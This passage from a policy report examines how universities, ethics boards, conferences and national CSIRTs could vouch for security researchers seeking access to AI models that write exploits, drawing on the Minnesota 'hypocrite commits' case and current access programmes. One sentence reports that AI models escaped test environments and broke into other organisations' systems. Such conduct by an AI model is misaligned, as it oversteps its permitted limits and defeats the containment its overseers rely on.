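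The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021) later published a frank account of its role. One reviewer had briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. The committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting because all four reviewers had recommended acceptance. In November 2020 the authors tweeted the abstract, and other researchers objected that the study had experimented on people. The conference chairs asked the authors to clarify this with their university. Wu and Lu submitted a form asking the IRB whether their work counted as human-subjects research only after that request, when the experiment was finished and the paper had been accepted.

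The IRB determined that the study was not human-subjects research and was therefore outside its jurisdiction. The reviewers kept the paper in the programme because of that ruling, although the board had not assessed whether the study was ethical.

American federal rules define a human subject, roughly, as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. Wu and Lu's argument fits that definition well, because they had collected no personal data and had written to a community about its procedures. The programme committee, which read the IRB documents in 2021, concluded that the authors had also given the board too little detail about the experiment.

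Even a better description might not have changed the ruling. The committee's members exchanged more than 170 messages and comments about the case and still disagreed on whether the study was human-subjects research. Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued over the same point. One of the academics who had first complained to the conference said that any harmful effect on people without their consent, including wasted time, is enough to qualify. Another reader thought it ridiculous to put a bad patch in the same category as a medical experiment.

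The dispute over whether the study was human-subjects research mattered because review boards usually don't look beyond that category. Kohno and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* that American boards often have the capacity to evaluate only how researchers treat their subjects directly, and that computer security is not their main focus. But security research can also harm people who are not ordinarily considered subjects. If a maintainer had merged one of the planted bugs and the researchers had failed to get it removed, the harm would have fallen on people running that version of Linux.

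AI-assisted security research would often fall into the same gap. A doctoral student who wants a model to write exploits for a hospital's infusion pumps may have no human subjects, and an IRB could correctly reply that it has nothing to review. An AI company would be wrong to accept that reply as ethical approval, because the IRB would not have assessed the project's risks.

### The ban and the review of 435 commits

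The matter seemed closed until April 2021, when the Minnesota group submitted patches from a different project, based on an experimental bug-finding tool. The patches were poor, and kernel developers suspected the deception was still going on. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, replied that "our community does not appreciate being experimented on", as Tom's Hardware reported, and banned all future contributions from the university. TechSpot's *Linux Foundation drops the ban-hammer on University of Minnesota* called it effectively a soft ban, because maintainers could still accept a patch from a umn.edu address with proof that it was a valid fix. Kroah-Hartman also posted 190 changes to undo as much of the university's earlier work as he could find.

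The suspicion about the April patches was mistaken. Within days the Technical Advisory Board said the patches appeared to have been sent in good faith, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) described them as well-meant but unnecessary and of poor quality. In *An open letter to the Linux community*, the researchers said the 190 earlier patches had addressed real bugs and had been correct as far as they could tell.

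On 26 April Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper. They wrote that they should have obtained approval from the kernel's leaders beforehand, and that they did not want the study to become a model for others. The conference chairs had been planning a vote on whether to retract it. The committee had already also examined the technical claims and found the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading.

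The kernel developers still had to check whether the University of Minnesota's other commits were unsafe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, they re-reviewed 435 commits and announced the results on 5 May. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Later commits had already fixed another 25, and 12 no longer mattered. Nine dated from before the research group existed, and the developers removed one at its author's request. An LWN reader counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for the work.

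About 80% of the commits were therefore fine, and none of the faulty ones was a further attempt at sabotage. Dozens of people had rechecked years of honest work because of three deliberately bad patches. An AI company that discovered one dishonest researcher at a university would have to make a similar decision about everyone else the university had sponsored. The ban also did little to address the method of deception, since the researchers had used Gmail accounts and could have done so again.

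It was also unfair to some people. On the mailing list, a developer asked whether the community owed the university an apology, because a message as late as 29 April had described commits from umn.edu addresses in general as submitted in bad faith. Cook agreed that the wording could have been better but defended the recheck as necessary diligence. A sponsored researcher who lost access to a model because of a colleague's misconduct would want a quicker way to clear their name.

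The Technical Advisory Board set conditions for regaining trust that look much like the duties of a sponsor. It wanted the university to review its researchers' proposals more thoroughly and to find an experienced kernel developer who could improve its patches and stop controversial studies at the idea stage. The ban was still in force in January 2022, when a maintainer who had forgotten about it accepted a patch from a umn.edu address, then offered to undo the change. Another developer thought it short-sighted to reject a valid fix. Kroah-Hartman (2022) answered that the group's recent patches had been incomplete and in places completely wrong, and that kernel developers should accept nothing more from the university "until further public notice". Lu protested that his group had been cross-checking its work and that the errors were not malicious. Kroah-Hartman accepted that incompetence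 can be hard to tell from malice, but said that with this track record the developers would treat it as malice.

Good intentions and internal review were not enough when the reviewers lacked the skill to catch bad work. This is awkward for a university that wants to sponsor security researchers, because an AI company would also have trouble telling a clumsy experiment from an attack.

The Linux kernel documentation has since added *Researcher Guidelines*, which welcome research on the code and on public records but require researchers to get individual developers' agreement before experimenting on them. Under these guidelines, developers have already consented to receive good-faith patches, but not intentionally flawed ones. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) describes research that followed these rules. The researchers sent developers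 fixes for 32 of the problems they had found, and their faculty's ethics committee waived review because the work would not deceive anyone.

### The Menlo Report

Security researchers already had a broader ethical standard than the one the IRB applied. The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 to adapt the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind American rules on human subjects, to research on computers and networks. The Menlo Report keeps Belmont's three principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

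| Principle | What it asks of researchers | What it would have caught at Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Obtain informed consent, and consider people whom the research affects indirectly | The researchers deceived maintainers without their consent |
| Beneficence | Minimise probable harm and weigh it against the benefits | A planted bug could have reached users, although safer methods were available |
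| Justice | Distribute burdens and benefits fairly | Overstretched maintainers did unwanted work so that researchers could publish |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check what the law allows, be open about methods and answer for the results | The researchers used false names and gave an unclear account of their patches |

The programme committee found problems under the first two principles. It suggested that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as informative and much less dangerous. It did not rule on justice or on law and public interest. The case against the researchers is more debatable there, because they disclosed their method in a paper and tried to keep the patches short to save the maintainers' time.

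Beneficence would probably be the most useful of the Menlo Report's four principles for exploit research with AI. A reviewer applying it would ask whether the student could attack an isolated copy of the system, who would learn of any flaw, and where the finished exploit would be stored. The human-subjects test does not cover these questions about machines and bystanders. But no body enforces the Menlo principles, and in the Minnesota case nobody applied them until the damage was done.

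### What conferences now require

Academic conferences have become the main enforcers of research ethics, because they decide what gets published. IEEE S&P announced rules for its 2022 meeting under which authors would tick a box if their research involved human subjects, and any reviewer with an ethical concern could tick another. Either tick would send the paper to a standing ethics committee, which could reject it regardless of its technical merit. IRB approval would not exempt a paper from this.

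The reviewers' box would have caught the hypocrite commits paper, because one reviewer had a concern and no formal way to make the others deal with it. The authors' box probably wouldn't have, because Wu and Lu sincerely believed they had no human subjects.

USENIX Security, another of the four leading conferences, went further by requiring an ethics section in every paper for 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski, Dralle and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, report that the rule surprised many authors. The conference rejected over 20% of submissions in its first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Such a rule would have made Wu and Lu write down who might be harmed and whether those people had agreed, but they could still have reached the wrong answer. They discuss ethics at length in their FAQ and conclude that the experiment was safe.

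Hantke and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers up to 2025 and interviewed 20 junior and senior researchers. They found that the top four conferences, which include ACM CCS and NDSS, still had inconsistent ethics rules that changed from year to year. Several interviewees warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, with authors having a language model write their ethics sections. Hantke and colleagues identified security researchers' lack of ethics education as a major obstacle to progress, and noted that the community often leaves it to universities to teach ethics.

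For controlling access to AI, the greater weakness is that conferences review finished work. A committee can refuse to publish an exploit months after a model wrote it, which may deter an ambitious academic but not someone who never intended to publish. Hantke and colleagues cite proposals to review research earlier, by having researchers pre-register their studies, as medical researchers do, or submit their plans to the "Federated Review Boards" that Dirksen and colleagues proposed in 2024. If universities shared such boards, a small college could get advice from people who understand exploits, and an AI company would have one kind of approval to assess instead of hundreds.

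### "After the Award" and approval on campus

A university with excellent reviewers could still be a bad sponsor if nobody there had the authority to give approval. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) studies what it calls the "authorization gap", the stage between an AI company granting an academic access and the academic's university permitting its use.

The study started with 15 programmes that offer academic and nonprofit researchers AI models, credits or computing power. Ten met the criteria set in advance, which included public terms and a current or future application round. AI companies ran six, universities or academic consortia ran three, and a public agency ran one. None was a cybersecurity programme. Two AI-assisted passes, each without access to the other's results, then coded each programme's public documents as they stood on 19 September 2026.

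Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, such as a signature from a particular office. Both passes found just three across all ten programmes. The documents were much vaguer about what happened after admission:

| What the public documents left out | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable or accountable for use | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
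| How long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A clear path from award to use without further institutional action | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The liability figure is most relevant to sponsorship. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was the only programme for which the two passes agreed on a stated division of responsibility, and both coded it as shared. That programme also deals with dual-use research, although in biology. It limited standard access to a year and high-risk access to about six months. Companies may therefore be more careful about accountability when a capability is dangerous, though a single programme is weak evidence of this.

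The second half of the study followed one award at an unnamed American university. Lavinda, a chemist, was both the author and the principal investigator, the academic in charge of the project. The award was a 25-seat workspace under a plan for scientists around the world that Anthropic had announced in August 2026. Anthropic verifies the principal investigator, who can then add the other researchers in the lab, in effect vouching for them.

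The university's policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda's request described supervised student work limited to public or unrestricted scientific information, and asked what approval was necessary. The system automatically created a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had sent a decision, asked for documents or named a person responsible. The university had still not replied when the study came out.

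The case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Lavinda chose the site because of personal involvement in it, and the starting date comes from the author's own report because the surviving screenshots don't show it. Eighteen days is also not very long for a university office that may have to read a vendor's terms and decide which data students may use.

The two AI-assisted coding passes agreed on liability for only six of the ten programmes. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.355. It was lower, at 0.275, for whether the award led directly to use. Much of the disagreement on liability arose because the programmes did not make clear whether a duty to administer accounts amounts to being liable for them. The two passes might also share misreadings, so even perfect agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement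 between two people with different backgrounds. All the figures describe public terms, which may differ from what a university negotiates privately.

Lavinda recommends that universities publish who decides on such requests, what evidence they need, how long decisions take and how to appeal. The University of Maryland documents several ways for its staff to obtain Claude, including cases where central support is unavailable. A sponsor of exploit research would need at least this much documentation before accepting any responsibility for how researchers used the model.

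### How well universities could sponsor security researchers

Some of the structure already exists. A university that joined Anthropic's cyber programme and chose which members of a security lab got access would be a sponsor in most respects. It could require a written plan, dismiss employees or suspend students who broke the rules, and close accounts when a contract ended or a student graduated.

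A university can also be held to its promises more easily than an individual. In confidential-data research, institutions already sign undertakings on behalf of the researchers they employ. But if the university's central administration apologizes or pays a fine, that may have little effect on the professor who runs the lab, who is usually the only person who knows what the students are doing. Lu ran the group whose work the IRB should have questioned. Under a plan that lets the principal investigator add lab members, he could have vouched for his own collaborators. For high-risk access, someone outside the lab would also have to approve the project.

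That person might be hard to find. Hantke and colleagues cite 2020 work by Macnish and van der Ham on IRBs' lack of technical expertise. A university with only one or two security specialists would probably have to ask the applicant's closest colleague. Large computer science departments could assemble a competent panel much more easily. If AI companies accepted only those departments, access would spread beyond big technology firms only to famous universities.

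Academic incentives encourage both caution and risk-taking. Researchers depend on their reputations, and after the Minnesota affair the researchers involved lost their paper and years of goodwill. Yet careers also depend on surprising publications, and an attack that works on a widely used system makes a better paper than a careful demonstration on a simulated one. Reviewers at IEEE S&P were enthusiastic about the hypocrite commits paper before anybody complained. The university benefits from the same publications and the grants that follow, so its administrators have some reason to approve ambitious projects. At the least, its ethics reviewers should not come from a department that gains from the result.

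Academics have publicly asked for both wider access and tighter control. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, independent audits and more disclosure by the companies. It did not necessarily favour making models like Mythos widely available. In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The letter, which does not discuss refusals, urges everyone who develops, deploys or tests cyber-capable models to disconnect them from the internet by default until standards for safer connections are agreed.

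A campus lab could not follow that advice literally with a model that runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, but it could confine the model's tools to a network with no route to the rest of the campus or the outside world. This would add a technical duty to the sponsor's job.

The signatories' universities, in countries including Argentina, India, Cyprus and Iceland, do not share a common system of review. Kohno and colleagues note that European universities often have no formal ethics review of research ideas and leave the decisions to researchers. IEEE S&P likewise warned that IRB determinations are not always required or available outside the United States. An AI company that demanded an IRB letter would exclude many honest researchers abroad for lacking a document that gave no protection in the Minnesota case. A technical review that any university could carry out against a published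 standard would be fairer and more informative.

Governments can still override a university's approval. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so a lab may have to consider its students' citizenship even when nothing leaves the campus. The June order against foreign users of Anthropic's models, which Poireault (2026) covered in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, would have forced labs to sort their members by citizenship if Anthropic had not switched the models off for everyone. Under a similar order that left the models running for Americans, a university would have to withdraw access from foreign doctoral students it had vetted itself, while their American colleagues continued the same project.

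## National CSIRTs and CERTs as gatekeepers

When a university vouches for a researcher, its own government may overrule it. A national CSIRT is part of a government or works on behalf of one, and it often already corresponds with the independent researchers whom AI companies find hardest to assess. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered several of these teams, and other public cyber agencies, access to their restricted models. The agencies have used the models for their own defensive work, but neither company has announced a role for them in vouching for outside researchers.

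### What a national team does

A national team collects reports of attacks, warns exposed organisations, and helps victims work out what an intruder did. It usually serves government departments and the operators of essential services first, and some teams also help small firms and the public. According to OpenAI, Ukraine's team, CERT-UA, handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecommunications.

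These teams belong to very different kinds of institutions. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does most of the national CSIRT's work. Germany's team belongs to an agency under the interior ministry, and France's to ANSSI, an agency under the prime minister. CERT Polska is part of a state research institute, while Japan's JPCERT/CC is an independent nonprofit. Britain's national team is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. An AI company that trusted national CSIRTs as a group would be trusting institutions of all these kinds.

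### Coordinating disclosure under NIS2

Article 12 of NIS2, the European Union's 2022 directive on the security of critical sectors, requires every member state to designate one of its CSIRTs as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The directive calls this coordinator a "trusted intermediary" between researchers and software makers.

If a researcher finds a flaw in an industrial controller and the manufacturer ignores her emails, she can ask the coordinator for help. The coordinator finds the right person at the manufacturer, helps the researcher with her report, and negotiates a publication date. If several companies use the faulty component, it manages the disclosure for all of them. If the flaw could do serious damage in other member states, it works with their coordinators through an EU network of CSIRTs.

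Over time the coordinator learns which researchers send accurate reports, which exaggerate, and which keep to agreed disclosure dates. An AI company would find that record more useful than most certificates. But Article 12 entitles people to report anonymously and requires the coordinator to protect their anonymity. The coordinator could share a researcher's record only with that person's consent, and it would have no record for someone who has always reported anonymously.

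### The Belgian safe harbour

Testing someone else's system without permission is a crime in most countries, even if the tester means well. NIS2 encourages member states to protect such researchers but leaves the method to them. Belgium has one of the clearest laws. Since February 2023 it has protected people who report flaws to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), which runs the national CSIRT. A 2024 law, which put NIS2 into effect, added deadlines. A researcher who finds a flaw in a Belgian shop's website must follow these steps:

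1. Test without any intent to defraud or do harm, and do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that the flaw exists. Viewing one customer record might be enough, and copying the whole database would not be acceptable.
2. Send a short notice to the shop and the CCB within 24 hours of finding the flaw.
3. Send a full report within 72 hours.
4. Publish nothing about the flaw without the CCB's consent.

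For the systems of some public bodies, such as the intelligence services, the researcher also needs a written agreement before starting.

This is the nearest existing model of a public body giving researchers permission to do something otherwise forbidden. However, the permission depends on what researchers do, and the CCB does not check who they are beforehand, so an unknown teenager gets the same protection as a professor. Anyone who breaks a condition loses the protection, leaving the case to prosecutors and courts.

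An AI company has to decide whether to trust somebody before the model writes the exploit, and a criminal who has the exploit won't care about missing a 72-hour deadline. The law also binds only Belgian authorities, so if the shop's server is in another country, prosecutors there may take a different view.

The reporting deadlines could still be a useful condition of access. A researcher with a less restricted model might promise to notify the national CSIRT within 24 hours of confirming a flaw. The AI company could see from its logs roughly when the model confirmed the flaw, and the CSIRT could tell the company whether a report had arrived. A missing report would be an early warning of misuse, and neither institution would have to judge the researcher's character. The main difficulty is that few national teams could read even a small fraction of the vulnerabilities that Glasswing alone has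 helped uncover.

### How FIRST admits and suspends teams

CSIRTs have had to decide which of their peers to trust since long before AI models could write exploits. FIRST, their international association, dates from 1990 and has roughly 800 member teams in more than 100 countries, including company and university teams as well as national ones. Anthropic accepts FIRST membership as evidence from testing firms.

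A team that wants full membership needs two existing members to sponsor it. A sponsor visits the team or inspects it remotely, checking things including whom the team serves, whether its management supports it, and how it protects confidential information. The application then goes to a membership committee, other members can object, and the board decides.

The main job of a FIRST sponsor ends when the new team joins. Sponsors don't supervise the team's daily work or pay compensation if it leaks a secret. They do risk some embarrassment in a community where people know each other, which probably makes them more careful than a stranger reviewing an application. An AI company could copy FIRST's site visits to check that a security team exists and keeps its exploits on an isolated machine. But two visits for every individual researcher would be far too expensive, and a researcher who knows no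 members would have trouble finding a sponsor.

FIRST's two best-known suspensions had little to do with the quality of the sponsors' judgment. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. FIRST is an American nonprofit, and technical information can count as an export, so it suspended Huawei's membership that September. This cut off the team that handles flaws in Huawei's products from an important forum for discussing such flaws, although networks around the world still ran on Huawei equipment.

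In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members, regardless of how individual teams had behaved. A reasonable argument for the suspension was that a Russian team might have had to hand over what it learned to a state that was attacking other members' networks. But incident responders also need contacts on the other side of a conflict, for example to get a hijacked server shut down.

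Both suspensions affected teams that had passed peer review and whose competence nobody had publicly questioned. An AI company could therefore rely on FIRST to identify real incident response teams, but FIRST could still suspend a team if its country's relations with the United States changed. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, so a researcher abroad who depended on a FIRST member to vouch for access to their models would be exposed to American law through both FIRST and the AI company.

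### What American public bodies received

OpenAI offers its most generous terms for public bodies in the United States. In September 2026, it agreed with the federal government's purchasing agency to approve "every verified government entity" for Daybreak Blue at half the standard usage price, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The offer covers federal, state, local and tribal governments, which can also request Daybreak Red at full price.

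A county government therefore gets Blue because of its status, while an independent researcher has to pass an identity check and then persuade OpenAI that the work is valuable. The policy makes sense if the main risk is a criminal pretending to be a defender, since a county government is hard to impersonate. It protects less against a dishonest employee, and OpenAI has not described how the county should choose its users.

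The pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is the closest OpenAI has come to working through an intermediary. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs MS-ISAC, which serves public bodies such as water utilities and schools but is not a national CSIRT. The pilot gives its first group of defenders access, training, and help confirming, prioritising and fixing flaws. OpenAI hopes to turn this into a method that MS-ISAC's other members could use.

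OpenAI has not specified who picks the first group. If the centre does, it already acts as a gatekeeper for organisations. That role would suit it because it knows which small utilities have someone who can use the model. But it would still be choosing among its own members, which are all public bodies or closely tied to public services, and an independent researcher who finds flaws in water pumps is not eligible to join.

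The pilot is part of a $1 billion commitment to provide subsidised access, training and support, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months, starting in the United States. Open-source maintainers and nonprofits are also eligible but apply directly to OpenAI.

### Ukraine and NATO

On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government for defending civilian infrastructure. Its partner is the Ministry of Digital Transformation, not the agency that CERT-UA belongs to. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, reports that Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco expected officials to use the models to sort through thousands of log entries after an attack, analyse code, keep inventories of systems and confirm vulnerabilities. The consul general said the main benefit was speed and that the aim was not to replace human defenders.

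OpenAI described the recipients as "Ukrainian teams". The ministry presumably has some say in which teams those are, but the company did not announce a rule for choosing them or mention private researchers. Ukraine would be an interesting place to include private researchers, because many civilian specialists have helped defend the country's networks since 2022. Including them would also be risky, because some volunteers have attacked Russian targets, and a ministry at war might not object if they used a defensive tool for such attacks.

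NATO's access is larger. The alliance has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a month. Its Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs its networks, has a role in providing OpenAI's models to NATO's core institutions. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) says the agency "gives" the institutions access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says the company works with the agency to provide it. Only the first account makes the agency a gatekeeper, and even then it would be choosing users within one alliance, much as a company's administrator chooses among employees.

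Participants in Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, also built and tested AI agents in Daybreak. Nobody has proposed using the results of such an exercise for vetting, but they could help, because instructors can watch how people behave with a powerful tool on a network where they can do no damage.

### European agencies as users

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access to OpenAI's cyber models. Zorz reports some of the results. ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and fixes are available for all of them. ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects those institutions, also used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers had assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

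CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real devices. After MikroTik released fixes, the researchers confirmed that these stopped the attacks they had seen.

National CSIRTs and CERTs have the technical skill to recognise good vulnerability research, which many university ethics boards lack. But all the examples describe agencies using the models themselves rather than vouching for outside researchers. Staff at CERT Polska can tell whether a stranger's bug report is correct, but they might not know whether the stranger also sells exploits to criminals.

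Their skill would suit operated access better. A researcher who suspects a serious flaw, but whose own AI access doesn't extend to writing exploits, could send the details to CERT Polska. Its staff would use the model to write a proof-of-concept exploit, test it on a device, and tell the researcher and the manufacturer whether the flaw was real, without ever giving the researcher the exploit. This would modestly extend what a disclosure coordinator already does, but the AI company would have to permit it, and the researcher would have to wait in a queue.

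### Anthropic's equivalents

Anthropic has also admitted public agencies to Project Glasswing. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* lists the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which houses a national CSIRT, alongside ENISA and NATO among the organisations that joined in June.

ENISA's case shows how long arranging access can take even when both sides want an agreement. After Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source who said the two sides were still working out the terms. By 7 July, ENISA and other European authorities had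 gained restricted access following "intense lobbying by Brussels", according to Euronews (2026). If the EU's own cyber agency needed lobbying and weeks of negotiation, a small country's CSIRT would probably struggle to get access for itself, and struggle even more to get it for researchers it wanted to recommend.

Anthropic's current rules for its top tier would also prevent ENISA from passing on its access, so a private researcher would have to join ENISA's team to use it.

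### The European plan for structured access

The EU has the most developed public plan for deciding who gets access to AI models. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that companies outside Europe decide who may use these models, often without publishing their criteria. The Commission and ENISA are therefore to write a "European Blueprint for structured access" by the end of 2026.

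The Blueprint should set criteria for several kinds of applicant. The Commission's list includes "research actors", public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and security companies. The Blueprint should explain how to identify each kind and what security each needs, and provide a way to speed up access for those who qualify. It should also contain a contingency plan in case an AI company or a foreign government withdraws access, as happened in June.

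National CSIRTs would be obvious candidates for identifying research actors, since their NIS2 duties already include dealing with people who report flaws, but the Commission has not assigned them that job. The Blueprint will only be guidance, so it would not oblige an AI company to accept anyone's recommendation. The Record called the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure and noted that the plan as a whole has no legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic might follow the Blueprint anyway to protect their standing in a large market and with a regulator that can fine them under the EU's AI Act.

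ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a secure platform where European organisations can test AI in realistic security work, and ENISA should decide who may use it. Participants must bring their own keys to the AI models, pay their own costs and take responsibility for their testing methods. A researcher whom OpenAI has rejected would therefore gain little from admission.

The plan also includes a pilot campaign for critical open-source software, in which member states, CERT-EU and companies can volunteer to "sponsor" a project by lending its maintainers skilled people or AI models and tools. The Commission does not make sponsors responsible for what maintainers do with the models. If CERT-EU lent a maintainer a restricted model, someone would have to decide who was responsible for its use, and the AI company would have to agree to the loan.

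### Cyber agencies that already license people

Critics of giving CSIRTs this role can point out that checking individuals is a licensing job, closer to what a medical board does than to incident response. It requires identity and criminal record checks, written decisions, appeals and renewals, and a team that traces intruders has no reason to be good at these tasks.

A few cyber agencies do vet security professionals or the companies that employ them. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which includes the national CERT, has licensed penetration testing providers since 2022, including people who work alone. Applicants must be "fit and proper", a test that takes into account convictions for dishonesty, among other things. A licence lasts two years, and the agency can revoke it. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority, which also includes a national CERT, began licensing security firms and accrediting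 individual professionals in 2023. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test government systems and requires the people who lead the tests to hold professional qualifications.

Singapore set up a separate office for licensing, which suggests that the work did not fit easily with the CERT's ordinary duties. These schemes also exist to protect customers who buy security services. A hobbyist who looks for flaws without a client may have no licence, and a licence to test a consenting bank's systems is limited evidence that the holder will responsibly handle an exploit that works on everybody's systems. Still, an AI company could already accept a Singaporean or Ghanaian licence as an attestation of identity and a clean record. This would require almost nothing of the agency and would help some researchers who have no well-known employer.

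### Staff, money and the missing teams

The first round of checks might need relatively few people. If vetting a researcher takes one working day and an employee works 220 days a year, vetting 10,000 researchers would occupy about 45 people for a year. That is roughly 2% of CISA's staff, which numbered about 2,400 at the start of 2026. A small country with 200 researchers would need about one person, or 10% of a ten-person team. Supervision would take much more staff time, because it continues for as long as the researcher has access and somebody has to be available when an alert arrives at night.

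CISA is poorly placed to take on either. It had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and lost around 1,000 of them within a year through dismissals, buyouts and resignations. The administration also asked Congress to cut nearly $500 million from its budget of about $3 billion. An agency that is giving up existing services would probably do new work slowly, and slow vetting would push researchers back to the companies' own forms.

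MS-ISAC lost all its federal funding in 2025. In March CISA cut about $10 million, roughly half of what the centre was receiving, and at the end of September it let the remaining funding agreement expire. The centre, which had offered most of its services free, began charging its members. OpenAI announced its pilot eleven months later. Subsidised AI access is valuable to the centre now that it has to persuade school districts to pay a fee, but it also gives the centre a reason not to annoy OpenAI. If the centre ever vouched for users, it might hesitate to report that one of them had misused the model, or to complain that OpenAI had wrongly rejected another.

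The records that vetting relies on have also had an uncertain future. In April 2025, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue under a US government contract, warned that its funding would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. If the funding had lapsed, researchers who found flaws might no longer have earned the public credits that Anthropic now accepts as evidence of competence.

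In its 2024 index, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted active national CSIRTs in 139 of 194 countries. These teams range from hundreds of specialists to a handful of people with a shared mailbox. If AI companies required a national CSIRT's endorsement, even talented researchers in countries without one would be shut out. A regional team could cover several small countries, but it would know each country's researchers less well.

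### The case for a limited role

National teams have some advantages over companies. The law gives them a public duty to improve security, and they don't sell code scanners to the people they would be assessing. They know researchers who have never worked for a large firm. In many countries a public body must also give reasons for refusing an application and allow an appeal, whereas Anthropic may end access at its sole discretion.

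An agency has nothing to sell, but it is still not neutral about risk. Ministers and journalists would want an explanation if it approved someone who then attacked a hospital, while hardly anyone would notice if it turned away 500 honest researchers. The safest course for an official is therefore to refuse anyone unusual, which often includes independent researchers. Some agencies also have intelligence links that give them other uses for a researcher's discoveries.

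Vetting researchers could damage the work CSIRTs already do, while adding only a little control over AI. Researchers report flaws to CSIRTs partly because these teams have no power over their careers. If a CSIRT could recommend withdrawing a researcher's access to the best AI models, someone who had accidentally gone too far in a test might not report the flaw they found.

Attestation based on disclosure records would avoid most of this. At a researcher's request, the coordinator could confirm to an AI company that this person had, say, reported fourteen genuine flaws in three years and published none of them early. It would state facts from its own files, so it would not have to investigate anyone's character or supervise anyone's work. The AI company would still decide how much weight to give the record and would keep monitoring the account. A patient attacker could build such a record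 on purpose, but fourteen genuine reports would take a lot of work and would leave fourteen fewer flaws to exploit. Beginners would have no record, and neither would researchers who avoid their national team because they distrust the government behind it.

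## Vulnerability-reporting laws and the neutrality of national bodies

Researchers who distrust their national CSIRT often worry about where their reports go after the team reads them. An intelligence service that learns of a flaw before it is fixed can use it to break into systems that run the software. Chinese law requires many such flaws to be reported to the government within two days. Since September 2026, European law has also required manufacturers to report unfixed flaws, but only those that attackers are already using. American and British agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own operations. A national body that vouched for AI users would therefore need to be neutral, meaning free from pressure to use its position for anything except vetting and defence.

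### China's rules of 2021

Three Chinese agencies published the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. Article 7 gives companies two days to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

Accounts differ on which companies must report flaws under China's rules. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* lists vendors, while Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists network operators. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, interprets the duty more broadly, as requiring any company doing business in China to report flaws in its own products and in products it uses.

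The regulations only encourage individual researchers to report to MIIT, but the ministry usually learns of their discoveries anyway. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with both the product's owner and MIIT, and they may not release proof-of-concept code or exaggerate a flaw's severity. The practical way to get a flaw fixed is to tell the company, which then has two days to tell MIIT. Article 9 also bars anyone from giving unpublished details to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but not a foreign CSIRT or a colleague at a foreign university.

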